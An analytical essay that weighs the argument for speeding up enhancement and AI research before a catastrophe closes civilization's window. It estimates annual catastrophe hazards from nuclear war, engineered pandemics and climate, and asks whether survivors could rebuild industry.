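# The window-of-opportunity argument for hurrying enhancement and AI research

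## What the argument says and where it comes from

The window-of-opportunity argument is a case for speeding up research into human enhancement and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents observe that such research depends on conditions most societies in history have lacked: surplus wealth, accumulated knowledge, working institutions and the freedom to pursue unsettling questions. A civilization's window is the period in which it has these conditions. Such a period can end, and a catastrophe might end the current one permanently. The proponents therefore conclude that humanity should hurry to do the research while it can, and some of them would hurry even if haste brought its own dangers.

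Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities, health or lifespan beyond the normal range, and transhumanism is the view that developing and using such enhancements is desirable. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, notes that some specialists use "existential risk" more narrowly, for events that lead directly to extinction or to some equally obvious long-term loss. The wider definition matters here because the window of opportunity could close without anyone dying.

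### The librarian in 3009

The fullest early statement of the argument is *Why safety is not safe* (2009), which a user named rwallace posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and bias. It opens with a parable set in June 3009, in which a librarian is travelling by horse and cart. In a university archive he has read a crumbling book from the "Age of Legends", full of plans for cities in the sky and voyages to the stars, and he wants to know what happened to the people who wrote it. A disaster large enough to destroy them should have left clear traces in the ground and in the records, but he can find none. He dies in bed forty years later without an answer. The sun grows hotter, the ecosystems grow poorer, and humans eventually die out like any other species, without having left the planet.

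This scenario involves no villain or explosion, which is why rwallace thinks it is realistic. Human ancestors could do something about a leopard or an enemy tribesman but almost nothing about slow decline, so evolution made people much better at noticing violence than stagnation. The post's historical examples are Imperial China giving up its ocean voyages, the fall of classical Mediterranean civilization, and the divergence of Argentina and the United States, whose prospects looked alike early in the twentieth century. According to rwallace, nobody fully understands these reversals even in hindsight. Progress survived each time because some other society carried on, but globalization may soon leave "no more outside". The proposed remedy is to create a new outside by settling the solar system and then the galaxy, which rwallace thinks may become possible within this century if progress continues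 as quickly as possible.

The post proposes space travel as the remedy and discusses technology in general. Readers immediately brought AI into the discussion. One of them also linked the argument to enhancement, using the label "risk transhumanist" for a person who wants to raise the intelligence of politicians, economists and scientists because the world is in danger.

### The last step in the Great Filter

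The post's gravest claim is that the present window may be the final step in the Great Filter. The term comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose paper *The Great Filter* (1998) starts from the fact that nothing in the visible universe looks colonized. The paper lists nine stages between dead matter and a civilization spreading through space, among them a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction, tool-using animals with big brains, and humanity's present position. About a billion trillion stars have produced no visible expansion, so at least one stage must be extremely hard to pass. The Great Filter is whatever makes the whole path so improbable. Humanity may have been lucky enough to get through the hard part already, but the outlook is bleak if it still lies ahead.

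Hanson also distinguished discrete steps from trial-and-error steps. A discrete step must succeed within a certain short time or fail for ever. A trial-and-error step can be attempted again, so failing today hardly changes the chance of succeeding tomorrow. In Hanson's terms, rwallace suspects that the step from Earth to the stars is discrete. If civilizations can instead fall and rise again many times, losing one window would cause a long delay and many deaths, but it would not decide the fate of the species.

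I think the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work suggests that the Filter gives the argument little support.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed several steps in the evolutionary past, such as the first self-replicators or the move to complex cells, that may be improbable enough to explain why we see no signs of extraterrestrial civilizations. Biological evidence is consistent with a Great Filter in the past but does not establish one, so he concluded that we cannot yet learn much about humanity's chances from Great Filter arguments.

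A filter in the future does not clearly support haste either. Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson from rwallace's. He suggested taking extra care of ecosystems, perhaps even if this substantially reduced economic growth, being cautious about dangerous physics experiments, and building sealed refuges where some people could survive a disaster. Two years earlier, in *Re: The Great Filter*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list, Hanson (1996) had put the chance of ever starting a wave of colonization at 1 in 10^20 if the filter lies ahead. A chance that small is a problem for anyone who recommends speed, because some of the many civilizations that failed would presumably have hurried too.

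One later argument does help rwallace a little. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that humanity neither sees hostile AIs in the sky nor has fallen victim to one, so civilizations destroyed by their own AI cannot account for most of the silence. If the filter is ahead of us, quiet endings like the librarian's become a somewhat more likely explanation. If the filter is behind us, the argument offers no reassurance about AI on Earth.

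### Six premises

The post is an essay and leaves its logic loose. Applied to enhancement and AI, the argument needs something like the following premises:

1. The conditions for advanced research are temporary.
2. A catastrophe or a decline could end them.
3. They might never return.
4. Enhancement or AI would bring great benefits, or would remove the danger.
5. Hurrying raises the chance of arriving in time.
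6. The risk that hurrying adds is smaller than the risk it removes.

The historical cases in the post bear on premises 1 and 2, but they give much less support to premise 3 because civilization continued elsewhere in every case, most clearly in that of Rome. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's observation that even a thousand-year setback is minor for a civilization that might last millions of years. rwallace's step from such setbacks to permanent loss relies on the disappearance of any "outside", a conjecture about a globalized world for which history offers no precedent.

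The "or" in premise 4 allows two readings. On the first, the technology brings great benefits, but people enjoy them only until the window closes anyway. A drug that doubled the healthy lifespan would be such a benefit, yet a society that had it could still destroy itself the following year. On the second, the technology ends the vulnerability itself, as self-sufficient colonies or a well-behaved superintelligence might. Arriving in time makes the future secure only on this second reading.

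The post supports premise 6 mainly by arguing that people find even imaginary dangers of progress vivid and scarcely notice the dangers of going without it. Bostrom's "good-story bias" lends this some support, since films and novels make dramatic scenarios feel more probable than dull ones. But he also notes that sudden extinction, with no warning and no heroes, makes a poor film, so correcting for the bias would raise the estimated probability of some technological disasters as well as of slow decline. And while a bias can explain why people might overrate a danger, it doesn't show how large the danger is.

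A little arithmetic makes premise 6 more exact. Let *c* be the chance that the window closes before the research succeeds, and *d* the chance that the new technology itself brings catastrophe when it arrives. If arrival without catastrophe makes the future safe, the chance of a good outcome is (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*). Hurrying lowers *c* to *c′* and may raise *d* to *d′*. It improves the odds only if

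(1 − *c′*)(1 − *d′*) > (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

As an invented example, if *c* is 10% and *d* is 5%, the chance of a good outcome is 85.5%. If haste cuts *c* to 8%, it improves that chance as long as *d* stays below about 7.1%, so *d* can rise by roughly two percentage points. If the danger of closure is instead 50% and haste can cut it only to 49%, *d* can rise by slightly less, about 1.9 points. Being very afraid that the window will close is therefore not by itself a reason to accept much danger, because the acceptable danger depends on how far haste would change the odds.

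The six premises do not establish what anyone ought to do without a rule for choosing. Bostrom proposed one that would work, "Maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb and acknowledged that there are other moral aims. Someone who gives more weight to the interests of people now living could accept the same six premises and choose a different speed for the research.

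### Four kinds of closure

Closure is the lasting end of the window, whether through extinction, unrecovered collapse, stagnation or prohibition. Bostrom's 2002 classification covers the same outcomes under different names. His "bangs" are sudden disasters, such as engineered disease, nuclear war or a badly programmed superintelligence, that wipe out intelligent life. In his "crunches", human life continues but never develops beyond its present limits.

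**Extinction** makes premise 3 trivially true, since nobody is left to reopen the window.

**Unrecovered collapse** is a breakdown after which people survive but never regain advanced technology. Bostrom worried mainly that the first industrial civilization will have used up the easily extracted coal, oil and ores, a concern the astronomer Fred Hoyle had raised decades earlier. Bostrom added that surviving records of past technology could make rebuilding easier.

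**Stagnation** can happen without a breakdown. Research can lose its funding, talent or purpose, or the remaining problems can prove too hard. Bostrom called the last case "technological arrest" and noted that progress has stood still or gone backwards in many places for long periods.

**Prohibition** is a lasting ban. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world and then uses surveillance or mind control to ensure that no revolt can succeed.

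People and libraries both survive under stagnation or prohibition, so a defender of premise 3 has to explain what would keep the window shut for thousands of years. Bostrom judged crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate people's thinking, though he would have reconsidered if technological and economic development slowed substantially. The librarian's world is a crunch that ends in extinction after a very long time, so rwallace based the case on the kind of disaster Bostrom considered less likely.

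### Three conclusions that people run together

The most modest conclusion, that humanity should not let research stop, needs only premises 1 to 4. If the conditions for research are fragile, might never return and make something valuable possible, they deserve protection whatever the right pace of research is. A government could act on this by keeping universities open, storing knowledge safely and resisting permanent bans, while still slowing the most dangerous projects.

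The first four premises don't establish that research should go faster. That claim also requires premise 5, which can fail even when the first four hold. If the most likely cause of the window closing is a weapon that faster research would produce, going faster may not change the chance of arriving in time. The claim also requires some form of premise 6, which holds automatically if going faster adds no risk.

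The conclusion that research should go faster even at a serious risk of disaster requires far stronger premises. It depends almost entirely on premise 6, which has to hold as a comparison of actual magnitudes. "Could" and "might" are no longer enough in premises 2 and 3, because the mere possibility that the window might close cannot outweigh a substantial probability of catastrophe. If the aim is a secure long-term future, premise 4 must also hold in its stronger sense, that the technology would remove the danger.

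The evidence in rwallace's post best supports the first conclusion. rwallace states the second by calling for progress "as quickly as possible", and leans toward the third by asking readers, at the end, to remember all this when they next consider the "alleged dangers" of technology.

### Security as a condition of transhumanism

Transhumanists want these technologies more than most people do, but their best-known statement of principles, *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003), does not endorse haste whatever the risks. It describes a loosely defined movement that studies how technology could improve the human condition, from longer healthy lives and better memory to the creation of superintelligent machines. The movement's core value is the opportunity to explore "posthuman" ways of living, those open to beings with vastly greater capacities than present humans have. Bostrom suggests that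 there may be great goods people today cannot imagine, just as chimpanzees cannot grasp what it is like to be human.

Bostrom sets global security, technological progress and wide access as the three basic conditions for the project. He calls security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" and says existential disaster is the one kind of catastrophe we must avoid no matter what, because an extinct or permanently crippled humanity would be unable to explore. He accepts lesser setbacks as inevitable and says transhumanism does not entail optimism about technology. He also thinks careful, incremental exploration may be indispensable, since people cannot know which parts of themselves they would give up until they understand the options better.

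Bostrom bases the case for speed on wide access. He writes that about 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman, and that the sooner the technology arrives, the fewer will die that way. (That is some 55 million a year, in line with the figure of more than fifty million in rwallace's post.) But he qualifies this with "other things being equal", and where speed and security conflict, he ranks security first.

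This does not fully refute the window argument. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, and a lasting ban or endless stagnation would do that. In the 2002 paper, he wrote that without technology the chances of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, because never developing it would itself be such a disaster. He also wanted superintelligence early because he thought it would help against other dangers. A defender of haste can therefore accept the rule of security first and argue that moving fast is safer. Bostrom's conditions do exclude accepting a higher total risk of existential catastrophe in exchange for earlier benefits.

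### The first objections

In the long comment thread on *Why safety is not safe*, one reader argued that holding back a particular technology might slightly raise the risk of stagnation while greatly lowering the risk from that technology. Unless somebody gives a reason to think otherwise, the commenter wrote, there is no real case for hurrying. This is an objection to premise 6, and it succeeds against the post as written because rwallace never compares the two risks.

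Another reader doubted that the proposed remedy, space colonies, had much to do with the disputed research. Few people were holding back space travel for safety reasons, so the argument fitted the space program better than AI. Colonies would also not protect people from a danger that could travel between planets, as a hostile AI might.

Some commenters in the thread wanted AI research to move faster. One called stagnation a far greater threat than any hypothetical rogue AI, and compared safety research on machines that do not yet exist to inventing the circuit breaker before discovering electricity. This commenter regretted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had once argued for haste, now urged caution. The history of technology partly supports the commenter's position, since engineers have usually learned safety from accidents. Others replied that trial and error cannot be relied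 on when the first failure may kill everyone, and that a nearer deadline makes safe AI harder to achieve without making unsafe AI any better.

A wartime example shows that there are options between stopping research and rushing it. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep secret a measurement showing that purified graphite could serve in a nuclear reactor, while Enrico Fermi wanted to publish it. One commenter thought secrecy was right in hindsight, because the German project depended on heavy water, whose supply the Allies could destroy. Another understood rwallace to mean that both men were right to continue their research. The two opinions are compatible because a scientist can keep working and still withhold a result.

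In the most useful comment, a reader said the disagreement was about the relative probabilities of stagnation and technological catastrophe. On this view, getting the first superintelligence right matters more than anything else if an AI could improve itself to that level very quickly, but speed matters most if that danger is negligible and the future depends on ordinary space colonization. The commenter thought that which of these is true was largely an empirical question. Another reader thought worldwide stagnation was unlikely without a totalitarian world government. A third doubted that any method of prediction could settle the question and recommended preparing for several futures at once. But that still means dividing money and attention among them, and doing so sensibly requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the window is to close.

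## How likely a catastrophe is to end research in any given year

A project that finishes a year early avoids one year of exposure to whatever else might close the window, so the danger that hurrying avoids is best measured per year. The annual hazard is the probability that the window closes in a given year if it has not closed before. When judging whether to hurry a technology, only the hazard from other sources should be included, because the technology's own danger is already counted against hurrying. For AI, this means leaving out AI disasters, which account for more than half of the total risk in some well-known estimates.

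For sudden catastrophes, the hazard is a sum over causes:

*h* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃ + …

Each *p* is the annual probability of some event, such as a nuclear war, and each *q* is the probability that the event would end advanced research for good. If a war has a 1% chance of breaking out each year and a 5% chance of then ending research permanently, it contributes 0.05% a year. Adding the terms is accurate enough when they are this small, but it treats the causes as separate, and real disasters can combine. In their literature review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out that a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. The sum can include such a chain if the whole chain is counted under the event that starts it, which raises that event's *q*.

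Most published estimates cover a century or run to a date such as 2100. If *P* is the probability over *N* years and the hazard stays constant, the annual rate is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*).

A one-in-six chance per century comes to about 0.18% a year. That is slightly more than a hundredth of one in six, because the risk in later years matters only if the world has survived the earlier ones. For small probabilities, dividing by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. If the annual chance is *h*, the chance of closure within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, which is the *c* of the earlier comparison. While that chance is small, each year saved lowers it by about *h*. The formula assumes a constant annual rate, which is a poor simplification if new technology keeps adding dangers.

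### What 200,000 years of survival can show

The best-supported figure is for natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated upper limits from the age of the species. If the extinction rate is μ a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is one in ten at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about one in a million at 1 in 14,000. They therefore concluded with modest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the modest-confidence limit to 1 in 870,000.

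The true rate may be far below these upper limits. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

The upper limit on extinction risk does not cap the risk of research ending, however, because a catastrophe could end research without killing everyone. Foragers could survive an eruption that would starve modern cities, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the objection that the long record does not reflect how fragile present civilization is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one estimate that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur once every 17,000 years. If one in a hundred of those ended research for good, they would add about 1 in 1.7 million to the annual hazard, which is still very little.

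Survivors may also underestimate past danger, because nobody is left to study histories that ended in extinction. If humans could only have evolved during ten million years without a large asteroid impact, they would find such a gap in their past however common impacts were. To measure this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could examine their own record. If that step comes at random, correcting for the bias less than doubles the ceilings on extinction risk, however long the step takes on average.

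If the extinction rate were high, the few lineages that developed science would mostly have done so early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and science takes a million years on average. The species that develop science before going extinct will have taken about 1,000 years, so their scientists will find that their species has a short history. Humanity's long history therefore remains evidence of a low extinction rate. Survivorship bias would severely weaken that evidence only if science took a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years, so that no lineage could develop it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia.

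Modern weapons raise a different difficulty because their record is short. The same calculation applied to the 81 years since 1945 gives a one-in-ten ceiling on nuclear war of about 2.8% a year, so eight decades without one are compatible with an average of one every 36 years. Observer selection probably distorts this record less than a record of extinctions, since a war that left half of humanity alive would leave many people to record it.

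### Disasters that research survived

A few twentieth-century catastrophes provide tests of *q*. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, roughly 3 to 4% of the world's population, and wrecked universities across Europe and East Asia. But physicists built the first nuclear reactor and the first atomic bomb during the war. The First World War and the influenza of 1918, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, did not stop research either.

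COVID-19 is a more recent case. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the deaths at more than 25 million but says the pandemic was not an existential risk. It closed many laboratories for a time, but vaccine research went faster than ever. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, and several were ready within one.

These cases justify a low *q* for disasters of similar size. They are much weaker evidence about larger ones, since none of them killed more than about a twentieth of humanity. In the Second World War, the mainland of the United States was almost undamaged, and the country took in many of Europe's scientists. A disaster that left no rich country intact would be a harder test, and none has occurred in the modern period.

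### Nuclear war

Researchers have surveyed opinion on nuclear war more thoroughly than on any other cause considered here. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters, or 0.26% and 0.05% a year over roughly twenty years. But 10 million deaths is an eighth of the toll of the Second World War, so research could easily continue after a catastrophe of that size.

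The Forecasting Research Institute had set a higher threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 4% among 88 superforecasters and 8% among 13 nuclear specialists, or about 0.05% and 0.11% a year. Their median estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100 were 0.074% and 0.55%.

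Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives a *q* for extinction alone of about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the specialists. These estimates are rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The full *q* must be higher because it also includes wars after which the survivors never rebuild advanced technology.

The risk from nuclear war depends heavily on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere and blocked sunlight. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and a competing model that produces less soot and milder effects. Some participants in the tournament thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even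 a global war would.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century, or about 0.001% a year. He went no higher partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for all-out war with present arsenals to cause extinction. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk had risen, citing the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He did not give a new number.

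Even a very small *q* can matter in a dangerous year. President Kennedy estimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. With Kennedy's lower figure, the risk of extinction from nuclear war in 1962 would have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most conservative upper bound on the annual risk from all natural causes combined.

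The yearly risk depends on both events and policy. The median specialist in the 2024 survey thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and that six practical measures, including a crisis communications network, would together halve it. This matters to the argument for haste because reducing the risk in each year is an alternative to shortening the period of risk.

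### Engineered pandemics

A natural pandemic is very unlikely to cause extinction, since it would have to reach almost everyone and kill almost everyone it reached. Ord put the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 per century and the risk from engineered ones at 1 in 30, or about 0.034% a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adds up Ord's figures for state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. The total for natural disasters, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage is 0.003% a year, about one-eleventh of Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

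Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* contrasted this with Ord's estimate, which is about 300 times higher. Part of the gap arises because Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that critics have called Ord's figure too high, and that other specialists in biological risk consider extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely but do not rule it out.

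The argument for a high estimate is that biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier to use, so more people could make a dangerous agent, and a few of them might want to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon. In one published scenario, a pathogen with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices. In another, an outbreak disrupts food, water, power and policing until society breaks down. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They warned that immune systems might fail to recognize these bacteria.

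By one estimate, infections that Europeans brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, a far larger share than any epidemic in the modern record has killed. Whole societies broke down, but conquest accompanied the epidemics, so the case does not show what disease alone would do. It is also a poor guide to how a population would fare with vaccines, filtered air and the ability to sequence a new virus within days.

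### Extreme climate change

Climate change fits the formula less well than war does, because it develops over decades and has no single date of onset. Ord's 2020 figure for it was again 1 in 1,000 per century, but in 2024 he revised the risk downwards for two reasons. Emissions were heading well below the worst of the standard scenarios. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, and thought it 95% likely to be below 5 °C. Much of the existential risk had come from the possibility that this warming would exceed the old range.

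The worst climate outcomes remain uncertain. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe, very high carbon dioxide levels break up low-lying clouds, which adds another 8 °C of warming, although the modellers stress the uncertainties. Some researchers call the extreme outcomes "dangerously unexplored". Still, nobody has set out a convincing route from climate change alone to extinction. Climate change probably adds more to the risk indirectly, through hunger, migration and conflict that make a war more likely or recovery from one harder.

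### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates disagree partly because they refer to different outcomes. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on the value of preventing existential catastrophe, collects several of the most alarming ones. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, though people might recover from a collapse. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for extinction by the same date, an estimate that includes the risk from AI and other future technologies. The overall medians in the 2022 tournament, 6% for extinction among specialists and 1% among superforecasters, also include AI. None of these figures can be used as *h* when AI is the technology to be hurried.

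Estimates still differ widely when everyone answers the same question. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of being killed in London by a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that the highest answer was 0.02% and the lowest 0.000000005%, a ratio of four million to one.

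The choice of base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, explains some of this. A forecaster may count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one case of nuclear use, as two, or as irrelevant because they happened in a world war and killed too few people to meet the definition of a catastrophe. In the last case the base rate is zero, so the forecaster needs another method. Some in the tournament used the "rule of three", by which 3/*n* is an approximate 95% ceiling on the probability per trial of an event that has not happened in *n* trials. For the 77 years to 2022 that gives 3.9% a year, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate. Others counted near misses, but had to decide which incidents qualified and how close each had come.

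Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. One reader of the tournament's announcement observed that, in a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. An Institute staff member thought this affected the specialists and superforecasters less, but added that forecasting very low probabilities has been little studied.

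The choice of participants may also have shifted the medians. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give them for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected general temperament as well as evidence about each danger. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups' estimates changed little after four months of discussion with incentives to share good arguments.

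A good forecasting record is evidence that a person handles base rates well, resists dramatic stories and revises estimates sensibly, which is some reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figures. But superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within about two years and often have many precedents. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) identify slow feedback on accuracy as a central obstacle to forecasting existential risk.

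The 2024 nuclear survey shows how long such forecasts take to test. Superforecasters gave a 99% chance of reaching 2045 without a catastrophe, and specialists gave 95%. If none occurs, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.04, so twenty years of waiting would barely help decide between the two groups. In an earlier survey, from 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None came, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, because events with a 20% chance fail to happen four times in five.

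### A range for the hazard

The evidence still supports a range, as long as the judgments behind it are stated. The table covers only sudden catastrophes and excludes AI, slow decline and prohibition.

| Case | Nuclear war (*p* × *q*) | Engineered pandemics | Climate and natural causes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05% × 2% = 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | about 0.001% |
| Middle | 0.11% × 10% = 0.011% | 0.002% | 0.001% | about 0.01% |
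| High | 0.11% × 50% = 0.055% | 0.034% | 0.002% | about 0.1% |

The low case uses the superforecasters' medians and assumes that war or disease would end research only by causing extinction. It adds no separate risk for climate change and uses Ord's estimate for natural disasters, about one in a million per year.

The middle case takes its chance of war from the nuclear specialists in the tournament. Their answers implied a 7% chance of extinction after a war that kills a tenth of humanity, and setting *q* at 10% allows for the possibility that survivors never rebuild. The pandemic figure is about midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the superforecasters' guess and Ord's, and has no independent support.

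The high case uses the specialists' estimate of the chance of war but assumes that such a war would have a 50% chance of ending research permanently. It also uses Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and his 2020 figures for climate change, other environmental damage and natural risks. The estimate would be higher still if unknown technologies were assumed to add dangers, but the hazard would then depend on the pace of research instead of being a fixed background rate.

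Over a century, these totals give a chance of closure of about 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Speeding up research by a year would therefore avoid a risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as a reasonable central guess. Between the low and high cases, the estimate for engineered pandemics rises about 300-fold, and the chance that a nuclear war would end research for good rises 25-fold. The chance of such a war happening, *p*, only doubles, so disagreement about it accounts for very little of the hundredfold spread. Narrowing the range would require finding out how hard it is to make and release a pathogen that could bring down civilization, and what the survivors of a very large disaster could rebuild.

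## Whether a collapsed civilization could regain advanced technology

The astronomer Fred Hoyle thought an intelligent species gets only one chance at high technology. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964, quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*), he argued that the first industrial civilization exhausts the coal, oil and high-grade metal ores, after which no species, "however competent", can advance from primitive conditions to high technology again. He expected the same of other planetary systems. If Hoyle was right, any collapse deep enough to end industry would close the window permanently, even if billions of people survived.

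The geochemist Harrison Brown had made the same argument in more detail ten years earlier, in *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954). Early miners found pieces of coal and crystals of copper lying on the ground, and drillers later reached oil with shallow wells. Modern industry needs complex machines to mine deep seams and extract metal from very lean ores, and those machines came from an industry that began with the rich deposits. Brown saw no physical law against running a civilization on sunlight, water power and atomic energy, but he thought humanity could make that transition only once. If machine civilization stopped, he wrote, it would "probably never again come into existence". He expected a farming world much like early eighteenth-century Europe to follow, with hardly any metal, that could eventually support about five billion people.

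Both men were predicting a permanent loss, not just a long delay. If survivors rebuild after five centuries, the window reopens for humanity, although everyone alive at the collapse will have died without any benefits the research would have brought them. The window has closed in the sense that premise 3 requires only if nobody ever rebuilds. An obstacle therefore supports Hoyle only if it makes rebuilding impossible, not just slow and miserable.

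### Survivors, farms and books

A collapsed civilization could regain advanced technology only if people survived the collapse. In a 2020 post, Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied collapse at several research institutes, asked whether such a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She called the work a first step. She later explained why she thinks extinction is unlikely in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview with the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave about eight million people, along with many of the tools and supplies of the dead.

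Eight million people in small, isolated groups could still lose many of their skills. In a companion draft on long-term recovery, Rodriguez draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation that most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher. In a large population, a few end up better and others can copy them, but a small group may have no such pupil for generations. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes in historical times, even though they had once depended on them.

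History gives stronger evidence that people could redevelop farming than that they could repeat any later step. People in several separate regions began to farm independently within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last ice age gave way to a stable, mild climate some 11,700 years ago. The discovery therefore can't have depended on one person's luck or genius. Florian Jehn is more doubtful in Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), part of a running literature review. He points out that modern humans lived for nearly 200,000 years without farming, so the step may be improbable unless the climate explains the wait.

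If the climate does explain it, a changed climate could also prevent it from happening again. Rodriguez wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later with a warning that she had become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme warming might last for hundreds of thousands of years and might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. The narrower warming estimates that led Ord to lower his climate risk in 2024 make this less of a worry, but some of the risk remains.

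The practical obstacles to farming look smaller. Many farms now sow hybrid crops and buy fresh seed each year, so survivors would need older varieties from seed vaults. Phosphorus is the hardest nutrient to replace, but crushed bones supply some of it. Rodriguez estimates that the methods of Britain's agricultural revolution would let one farm worker support five other people. She adds that a society could get stuck well below that level if its harvests only just feed everyone, because nobody would risk part of a harvest on a new method.

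Written knowledge is the best protection against such traps. Books can last for centuries in dry air, and of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, Rodriguez counts around 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, privately asked his chief librarian about microfilming the essential record of civilization and burying perhaps ten copies. The librarian sketched a plan for 500,000 volumes, but the two dropped it, partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

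A surviving library may still be hard to use. The science writer Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilization, told 80,000 Hours that existing books explain how people do things now, which is little help to a reader with none of the tools. He wants manuals that lead from each level of technology to the next. People would learn even less from objects alone. They could see the Pantheon and the Colosseum for many centuries after they had mostly forgotten how to build in concrete, a skill that Rodriguez says they did not recover until 1824.

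### Coal and its substitutes

Hoyle's argument is most plausible for energy, because burning a fuel destroys it. He treated coal and oil alike, but Dartnell says that most of the easily reached oil is gone, while plenty of coal remains close enough to the surface for open-cast mining, notably in China and Russia.

Rodriguez gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, which was the largest coal mine in the world in 2018. It produced about 100 million tons that year, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. She concludes that survivors could reach the coal without very advanced equipment because it is a surface mine. The comparison is encouraging, but the mine's output depends on enormous machines, and people with shovels and carts would dig far more slowly, even if they lived close enough to use the coal. Annual output also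 doesn't show how much coal would be left after another century of mining.

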